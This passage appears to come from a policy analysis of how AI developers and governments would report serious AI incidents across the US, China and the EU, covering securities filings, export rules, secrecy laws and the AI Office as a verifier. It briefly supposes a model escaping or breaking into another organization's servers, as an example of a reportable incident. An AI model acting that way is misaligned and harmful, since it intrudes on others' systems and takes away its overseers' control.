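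The Paris Call goes further by promising alerts about incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China, which agreed to set up an incident channel, did not sign it, so an alert could reach France before it reached either of them.

The Seoul text says that when details are too sensitive to publish, companies should share them with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". Chinese officials would therefore see OpenAI's public framework but not the details, which would go to Washington.

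### Would a rival believe the firm?

Neither the United States nor China can easily use access to its market to get information from the other's developers, because OpenAI has no ChatGPT sales in mainland China to lose and many Americans who use Chinese models download them. Each government would have to rely on what the developers publish or on what a third party such as the AI Office tells it.

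A company's statements are more credible when someone can punish it for lying. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so a false statement about a serious accident could expose it to claims from shareholders as well as regulators. American securities rules also require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and Chinese officials can read the filing as soon as American shareholders can. The rule covers the company's own systems, so it would mostly not apply if one of its models broke into another organization's systems.

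The US government can delay such a filing if the attorney general finds that it would endanger national security or public safety. Stopping a company from publishing on its own initiative is harder, because American courts rarely block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere. The government would find it much harder to suppress a notice that a model had entered servers in Ningbo than to suppress a bomb design.

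American export rules exempt published information but require a licence for a private transfer of controlled technology to the Chinese government. An American developer may therefore find it legally easier to publish an account of how its model escaped than to share it privately with the Chinese government. Classified test scores would stay secret either way.

Under China's secrecy and data laws, a Chinese firm's voluntary report mostly contains what Beijing is willing to let it disclose. An American firm is freer to contradict its government, as Anthropic did when it published its own account of the June export order. But an American firm's silence is still hard to interpret, because Washington can ask a firm to keep quiet without issuing an order, as the NSA reportedly did over cryptography.

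The EU might be a more convincing source of information for both the United States and China. Its AI Office can question American and Chinese developers under the same law and could publish a yearly finding on each, much as the IAEA reports its conclusions about nuclear material without releasing the figures behind them. The US government might believe such a finding about DeepSeek sooner than a statement from the Chinese government. Chinese officials would remember that the EU is an American ally, but also that it has publicly threatened to recall American models. To be useful, the finding would have to say whether the developer let officials examine its internal tests, which European law may not entitle them to see.
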